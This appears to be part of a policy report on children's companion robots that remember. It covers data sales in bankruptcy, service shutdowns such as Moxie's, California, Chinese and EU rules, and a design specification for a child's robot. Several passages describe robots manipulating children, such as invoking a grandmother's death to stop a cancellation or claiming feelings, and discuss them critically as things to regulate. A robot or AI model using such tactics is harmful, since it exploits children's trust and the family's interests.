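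Toysmart, an American online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, closed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer database, including family profiles with children's names and birth dates. Its privacy policy had promised never to share such information with third parties. The FTC sued, then proposed a settlement under which Toysmart could sell the data only together with the whole website, to a buyer in a related business that would follow the privacy policy. No suitable buyer came forward, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the database destroyed.

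Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has required a court to approve any sale of personal data that would break the company's privacy policy. An independent ombudsman advises the court on the risks to customers. The rule mainly helps people whose company made them a strict privacy promise. 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with about 15 million customers, had told them that their data might be transferred in a bankruptcy. After it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, more than two dozen states went to court to oppose a sale without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked the company to delete their data. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

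A robot maker's database would reveal much more about a family than Toysmart's did. A buyer might use ten years of Ana's conversations for advertising or to train a model. But it might also restart the servers with the robot's memories intact, which is what the family wants most. Embodied hoped another company would take over Moxie. If a maker had promised never to transfer any data, such a rescue would bring back the robot without its memories of the child. Parents who rushed to delete everything before the sale, as many 23andMe customers did, would also lose the history unless they had a copy. The family can choose sensibly only once it knows who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do.

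### Does a maker owe a child a robot for life?

Companies that make social robots often fail, as Jibo's maker and Anki, the maker of Cozmo, did. If a maker had a 10 percent chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting from Ana's fourth birthday to her eighteenth would be 0.9 to the 14th power, or about 23 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would be slightly less than half. These yearly figures are invented, but a family that relies on one start-up to keep its memories for a whole childhood is taking a large risk.

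Embodied ended the service because it ran out of money, so the shutdown wasn't domination in Pettit's sense, although the company had chosen a design that couldn't work without the service. The difference matters because a legal duty can restrain a company that has money but can't make a bankrupt one pay. When Amazon ended the business version of its Astro robot in 2024, it refunded the full price of $2,349.99 and added a $300 credit, according to Popular Science. Embodied's customers were far less likely to get compensation, although they had a stronger emotional case for it.

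A permanent duty would also be expensive. If the servers cost $5 a month for each robot, fourteen years of service would cost $840, more than Moxie's final price. A maker would have to either charge for this in advance, so that fewer families could afford the robot, or not sell it at all. Some of the robots that were never sold might have been good ones, like the Jibo prototype in Scassellati's study. Large companies could bear such a duty more easily than start-ups, so families might have fewer makers to choose from and depend more on each of them.

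Another view is that loss is part of growing up. One parent in Yang's survey compared the end of Moxie to the death of a pet, which parents should help a child understand. Some evidence supports this view, since the children who had to give up Qrobot did not become more anxious. The Moxie videos show children hearing the news or saying goodbye, and there seems to be no study of how they were a few months later.

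Children can cope with a loss, but that doesn't excuse a company for causing one carelessly. Parents don't have a healthy dog put down to teach a child resilience, and when a dog is dying, they usually try to give the child time to say goodbye. A company that can't promise to run a robot forever can still warn families early and honestly. If the robot has recorded ten years of Ana's life, the company can also give her family the recordings, which costs much less than running the servers for another year.

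## Proposed design rules and where they conflict

When a robot's maker is closing, early warning and a copy of the recordings would help the family. Researchers, ethics committees and lawmakers have also proposed rules for the years before a closure, covering what the robot stores, how it talks to a child and how it eventually becomes less important to her. Most of these proposals are about chatbots or robots in general, and nobody has tested any of them on a robot that a child has had for ten years.

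### Rules about the memories

If the memories stay in the home, the maker has less to leak, sell or charge for. Yang and colleagues propose that stored memories, basic conversation and play should keep working without the company's servers. An export that other robots can read would also make the family less dependent on the maker. European law gives families some rights to this data. The GDPR lets people take away data they have provided, and the EU's Data Act requires makers of connected products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 to give owners access to the data these products generate. Neither law clearly covers the robot's notes about Ana, because the software inferred them.

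Home storage makes the family responsible for backups. A family could lose fourteen years of memories to a fire or a forgotten password, and nobody has measured how many families would manage backups well.

A list of memories that the family can read and correct would help with wrong or outdated entries, such as the note that Ana broke her lamp. ChatGPT has let users view and delete saved memories since 2024, and the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The main drawback is the time it takes to read the list. If the robot adds ten entries a day, the list grows by 3,650 a year, and reading them at 15 seconds each would take about 15 hours. To keep the list short enough that parents will read it, the robot has to forget things. A list limited to 100 entries would take 25 minutes to read, but once it was full, the robot would have to drop an old entry whenever it added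 a new one.

California has gone furthest towards forgetting by default. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots that allow users under 18 must not carry those users' earlier conversations into later ones unless a parent turns this on. The company may still use information that identifies the child, keeps her safe or reflects her preferences. Under this default, a robot could greet Ana by name but couldn't ask how yesterday's swimming lesson went, which makes it much like the robot whose memory is wiped every night.

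An earlier version was even closer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that would have required companies to permanently delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot have a memory. The final law only stops the chatbot from using old conversations, so a company that keeps them could still leak them.

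For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law lets a chatbot store conversations for the user to reopen, provided the company doesn't build a lasting profile from them. This rule resembles the distinction between dated events and general descriptions of a child. But if a parent turns on the memory for a younger child, the law sets no comparable limit on profiles, even though a profile of a seven-year-old goes out of date faster than a 16-year-old's.

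A ban on using memories to sell things or to stop people leaving would address manipulation. The best evidence for it comes from the experiments on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues. Adam's Law forbids companies to sell children's information or to target advertising with what a child has said in earlier chats. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship. If Ana mentions that she wants a scooter, her robot could show her a labelled scooter advertisement during that session but couldn't save the wish to target her with one at her birthday.

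The law is less clear when a robot responds to a customer's cancellation by bringing up her grandmother's death, because that appeal doesn't mention money. A simpler rule would keep the robot out of cancellations and let the family cancel on a website. The maker would lose some subscriptions and might charge more for the robot to compensate.

### Rules about what the robot says and does

The CNRS Ethics Committee's *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024) endorses earlier French advice that makers should tell people they are talking to a machine, limit how much personality they give it, and discourage users from assuming that it has moral qualities. BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, treats deception and loss of privacy as hazards that a designer should assess. IEEE 7001, a standard from the international engineers' association, grades how well a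 system can explain itself. At one of the higher levels, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, so Ana could ask, "Why did you bring that up?" and hear which memory the robot had used. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, also calls for transparency and protection of children's data, and like the other documents it is voluntary.

Adam's Law requires companies to follow some of this advice. They must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children that it is conscious or capable of emotion, or that it understands them because of their special relationship. That probably rules out "I missed you". The robot could instead say, "It's nine days since we last talked," which is true and still shows Ana that it kept track.

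Such a rule makes a robot somewhat less warm, and it may not be enough, since most children in the Dutch project kept believing that Cozmo had feelings although it couldn't hold a conversation. A robot's face and movements matter too, a point reflected in the French advice on limiting personality. Yang and colleagues would extend honesty to advertising. They want regulators to ban marketing that implies a robot will always be there, and to require warnings about attachment like those about the side effects of medicines.

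To keep a robot from replacing people, Meng and colleagues suggest activities that need a parent or sibling to complete them. A robot could also start a breathing exercise when a child is upset, then hand over to a parent after a few minutes. The studies in which parents joined in give this idea some support, but the researchers didn't test it because they couldn't modify Qrobot, a commercial product. The approach also requires an adult with time to spare.

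Steering a child towards people is itself a form of influence. Under the French advice, the maker of a robot designed to change people's behaviour should tell them so, get their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. This should be easy here, because "I think your dad would like to hear about this" works just as well if Ana knows why the robot says it.

The same researchers want robots for autistic children to become less central over time, with shorter sessions, less talk from the robot and occasional pauses in which the child has to turn to somebody else. This tapering would limit both dependence and the robot's tendency to replace people, but a maker that charges by subscription would be encouraging its customers to cancel.

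### Rules for the end of the service and of childhood

Offline functions would keep a child from losing everything when the robot's maker closes. Yang and colleagues propose building the robot in layers, with full abilities when it is online, fewer on the home network, and basic companionship with no connection. Their evidence comes from 72 adults' responses to videos, but Sony's first robot dogs also showed that a robot can keep working for years after its maker stops supporting it. A layered robot would need more expensive hardware, and a language model small enough to run on it will usually converse less well than a large one in a data centre.

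They also suggest that regulators require a plan for closure before a robot goes on sale, backed by insurance or by money in escrow, held by a third party until it is needed. The maker could also put the robot's software in escrow. Suppose servers cost $5 a month per robot, and two engineers cost $150,000 for six months. Six months of orderly closure would then cost $45 per robot for a maker with 10,000 robots in homes, but $180 for one with 1,000. These prices are invented, but they suggest that an orderly closure would cost far less than running the service for a whole childhood. As the program OpenMoxie showed, the software alone would help few families, so the fund should also pay somebody to help them install it.

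Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens for ending a relationship with a chatbot. They drew the chatbot as a cloud because people know that clouds don't last. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the chatbot suggests finishing. It describes their time together as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end", and the app then lists what the user has achieved with other people. The researchers based the design on Reddit posts and theories of grief, and offer it as a starting point for discussion. Making the ending clear should keep users from repeatedly trying to bring the old companion back. But if her robot says goodbye because she has made a friend, a child like Ana could wrongly conclude that making friends means losing the robot.

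Handing over the archive when Ana reaches adulthood would let her control it and delete it. The GDPR and UN guidance on children's rights support this in general terms, but Adam's Law protects children only until they turn 18 and does not cover what happens next. Britain's Child Trust Funds, savings accounts that became the child's at 18, show how a handover can fail. In 2024 the tax authority said more than 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed theirs. A robot's maker should therefore tell Ana about the archive well before her birthday, rather than rely on her parents to do so.

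### Which rules are law in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a talking family robot? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if it can sustain a relationship |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119), California | Signed in September 2026; main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Yes, if it allows child users |
| California's SB 867, on AI toys | Signed in September 2026; sales ban still to start, and ends on 1 January 2031 | Only if it is for play by under-16s |
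| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Probably |
| EU ban on AI that exploits people's age | In force since February 2025 | Yes, but only where significant harm is likely |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Adopted; applies from August 2030 | Only if it is for play by under-14s |

California's existing law (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) requires companies to tell children that they are talking to AI and to remind them to take breaks. Adam's Law replaces these duties with stricter ones. It sets no separate date for deleting the old duties, so the deletion will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Children may have less protection during those six months.

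The ban on AI toys is the strictest of these rules. It forbids anyone to make or sell a toy containing a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban had not yet begun on 3 December (Belsky, *When a toy becomes a friend*, 2026). Families may keep toys they already own, but the wording seems to forbid reselling them.

The ban's coverage depends on its definitions. A toy is a product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by under-16s, so a new Moxie would almost certainly count. UBTECH's U1, which only adults can buy, probably wouldn't, even if a child used it every afternoon. A companion chatbot must respond in natural language and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The maker of a talking toy that forgot everything each night could argue that the toy doesn't meet this definition. Courts might disagree, but California's law already contains a distinction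 similar to this report's, between robots that remember and robots that don't.

China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating and sustain emotional interaction. Just Security reports that they cover text, images, audio and video, but exempt ordinary customer service. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they are in force. Providers must carry out safety assessments and take steps against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They must not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional reactions, China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) reports. The definition concerns the service, not the device, so a talking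 robot like the U1 seems to fall under it. The Familiar may escape both China's and California's rules because it acts like an animal and avoids spoken conversation.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges. Pressing a fourteen-year-old to keep a subscription would probably not be harmful enough to be banned. From 2030, the EU's new toy regulation will also require makers of digital toys to consider children's mental health.

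### Forgetting and continuity

A robot that forgets won't remind a teenager of fears they had as a small child, but it also can't share the joke about "the guard". Part of this conflict disappears if the family keeps its own recordings, as in the settlement over Ana's birthday party, since the family still has the party after the robot forgets it.

The default still matters because few people change it. A robot that forgets by default will lose things nobody thought to save, and the loss is permanent unless it offers the family the recordings before deleting them. A robot that remembers by default will keep things nobody thought to delete. For Ana at four, forgetting seems the better default, since there is no good evidence that children her age benefit from being remembered by a robot. For her grandmother, who has dementia, the robot should remember by default, so a single setting would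 not suit the whole household.

### Parental dashboards and the child's privacy

Yang and colleagues want parents to have a dashboard that shows how often the child talks to the robot, analyzes the affectionate language she uses, and warns of dependence. This would help parents notice a problem that the company has no commercial reason to mention. But to count how often Ana says "I love you", software has to read everything she says, and she may stop confiding in the robot once she knows.

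The warnings may also measure the wrong thing, since heavy use can accompany either transfer or substitution, and nobody has established how much use indicates dependence. A dashboard could instead show total minutes per week and ask parents about things they can observe, such as whether Ana still invites friends home. Weekly totals also wouldn't reveal that she was awake at two on Tuesday morning. Ana should see the same screen as her parents, and from about twelve she should have a say in what it includes. In the United States, her say can't override parents' right under COPPA to review what a company has collected from a child under 13.

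### Tapering and distress

The withdrawal trial is somewhat reassuring because parents reported no lasting distress after the robot disappeared. But Meng and colleagues removed the robot all at once and didn't test tapering, which could be gentler or could drag out the loss. The children who kept the robot became calmer, and a taper might take that benefit away from an anxious child.

How the robot tapers probably matters too. If it simply talks less, Ana may think she has upset it. If it pauses unpredictably, she may treat the pauses as a fault and keep trying to wake it, much as chatbot users got stuck trying to repair a changed companion. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, wanted California to ban unpredictable rewards for children. A robot that is only sometimes available could provide such rewards by accident.

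A regular schedule that adults explain in advance would avoid some of this. If Ana's daily limit starts at 30 minutes and falls by a tenth each week, it reaches about five minutes after 17 weeks (30 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 5). Her parents could stop the schedule if she slept badly for more than a week or two. They should also plan what will replace the robot, because she might otherwise spend the time on a tablet. If a child has nobody to turn to, adults should find someone who can fill that role before they start reducing her time with the robot.

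### Local storage and safety alerts

If a company can't read Ana's conversations, it can't notice that she is talking about suicide. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam's Law will require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law's text lets a company respond to a credible and imminent threat either by alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's or by connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The company may not choose the first option if alerting the parent risks serious harm to the child.

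Software on the robot could make that connection without sending ordinary conversations to the company. It would probably miss more cases than a larger model in a data centre, and the company would find it harder to learn from the software's mistakes. The robot could therefore send only encrypted copies of flagged conversations to a trained reviewer.

Even this limits the family's control. Once a company has notified a parent under the law, or knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and can't delete her account in that time. If Ana asks the company to delete everything on her eighteenth birthday, it may have to refuse part of her request. That seems justified, since the records could show that the robot had encouraged her to harm herself.

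Storing data at home can also limit research. The CNRS Ethics Committee wants an observatory to collect large amounts of long-term data on how people use social robots and are affected by them. Families who keep all their robot's data at home wouldn't be included unless they volunteered. They could send summaries, such as minutes of use per week and answers to questionnaires, without sharing any conversations.

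### Fewer rules, a duty of loyalty, or no robot at all

Some people think companion robots need no special rules because privacy, consumer and product-safety law already forbids much of the worst conduct, parents know their own children, and the evidence of harm is thin. Business groups made related arguments against Adam's Law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the law's duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups.

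The objection to prescriptive rules has some merit. The law limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, which suits an app with one user per account better than a robot that talks to a whole family at dinner. The objection about cost is weaker for the final version of the law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from outside audits until 2032. At Moxie's final price of $799, a maker would have to sell about 626,000 robots in a year to reach that threshold. Parents also can't see the company's tests of which memory keeps a child talking, so they can't judge them.

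A second alternative is a duty of loyalty. The law scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies entrusted with people's data shouldn't use it, or design their products, against those people's interests. Such a duty could cover tricks that nobody thought to ban, including the remark about Ana's grandmother. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a similar proposal in 2019 because directors also owe duties to shareholders, and a company that profits from its users' attention can't easily serve both users and shareholders. They also feared that a vague duty would replace firmer rules.

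It is also unclear to whom the maker of a family robot owes loyalty. Ana's parents pay for the robot and may want to know her secrets. A court would have to decide whether loyalty to the customer means telling them. The duty of loyalty would work better if it put the child's interests first and came with a few clear bans, such as one on the robot taking part in cancellations.

Others would keep these robots away from young children altogether. *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says the pause on AI toys is meant to allow time to develop safety rules. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the advocacy group Children Now as the bill's sponsor and retailers among its opponents. The case is strong for small children, because a four-year-old can't consent, may believe what the robot says about itself, and has no proven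 need for a machine that remembers her.

The temporary ban might deprive an anxious child of some relief, and a child in foster care of a record that nobody else would keep. A child who is four when the ban begins will be eight when it ends. The ban has no exception for research, though a robot built for a study may not count as a toy. If researchers avoid the subject until 2031, lawmakers will know little more then than they do now.

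### A specification for Ana's robot

Suppose her parents buy a robot anyway. The settings below combine the rules with the compromises above. The exact ages and limits are guesses that a designer should test.

| Part of the design | Setting | What the family gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Memories stay on an encrypted drive at home, and the family can export them | The company can't recover them if the family loses the drive and its backup |
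| Memory before age seven | The robot keeps Ana's name, preferences and safety information; her parents may save recordings separately | It can't continue yesterday's joke |
| Memory from age seven | If Ana and her parents agree, it keeps up to 100 entries that they can all read; each expires after a year unless they renew it | It forgets most ordinary days |
| Private entries from age twelve | Ana can hide entries from her parents, as far as the law allows | Her parents may learn of some problems later |
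| Talk | It never claims feelings, and it says which memory it used if she asks | Some warmth |
| Money | It never mentions prices, subscriptions or cancelling | A higher price, perhaps |
| Time with people | Half of its games need another person, and the family puts it away for two weeks each year | Convenience on busy evenings |
| Danger | Software on the robot offers a crisis line and sends only flagged conversations to a trained reviewer | Complete secrecy |
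| End of service | The maker gives six months' notice, backed by money and software in escrow; stories and games work offline | About $45 to $180 at purchase, on the invented costs above |
| Adulthood | The maker tells Ana about the archive at sixteen and gives her control at eighteen | Her parents need her agreement to keep private recordings of her |

Until Ana is seven, this robot would behave almost exactly like the one whose memory is wiped every night.
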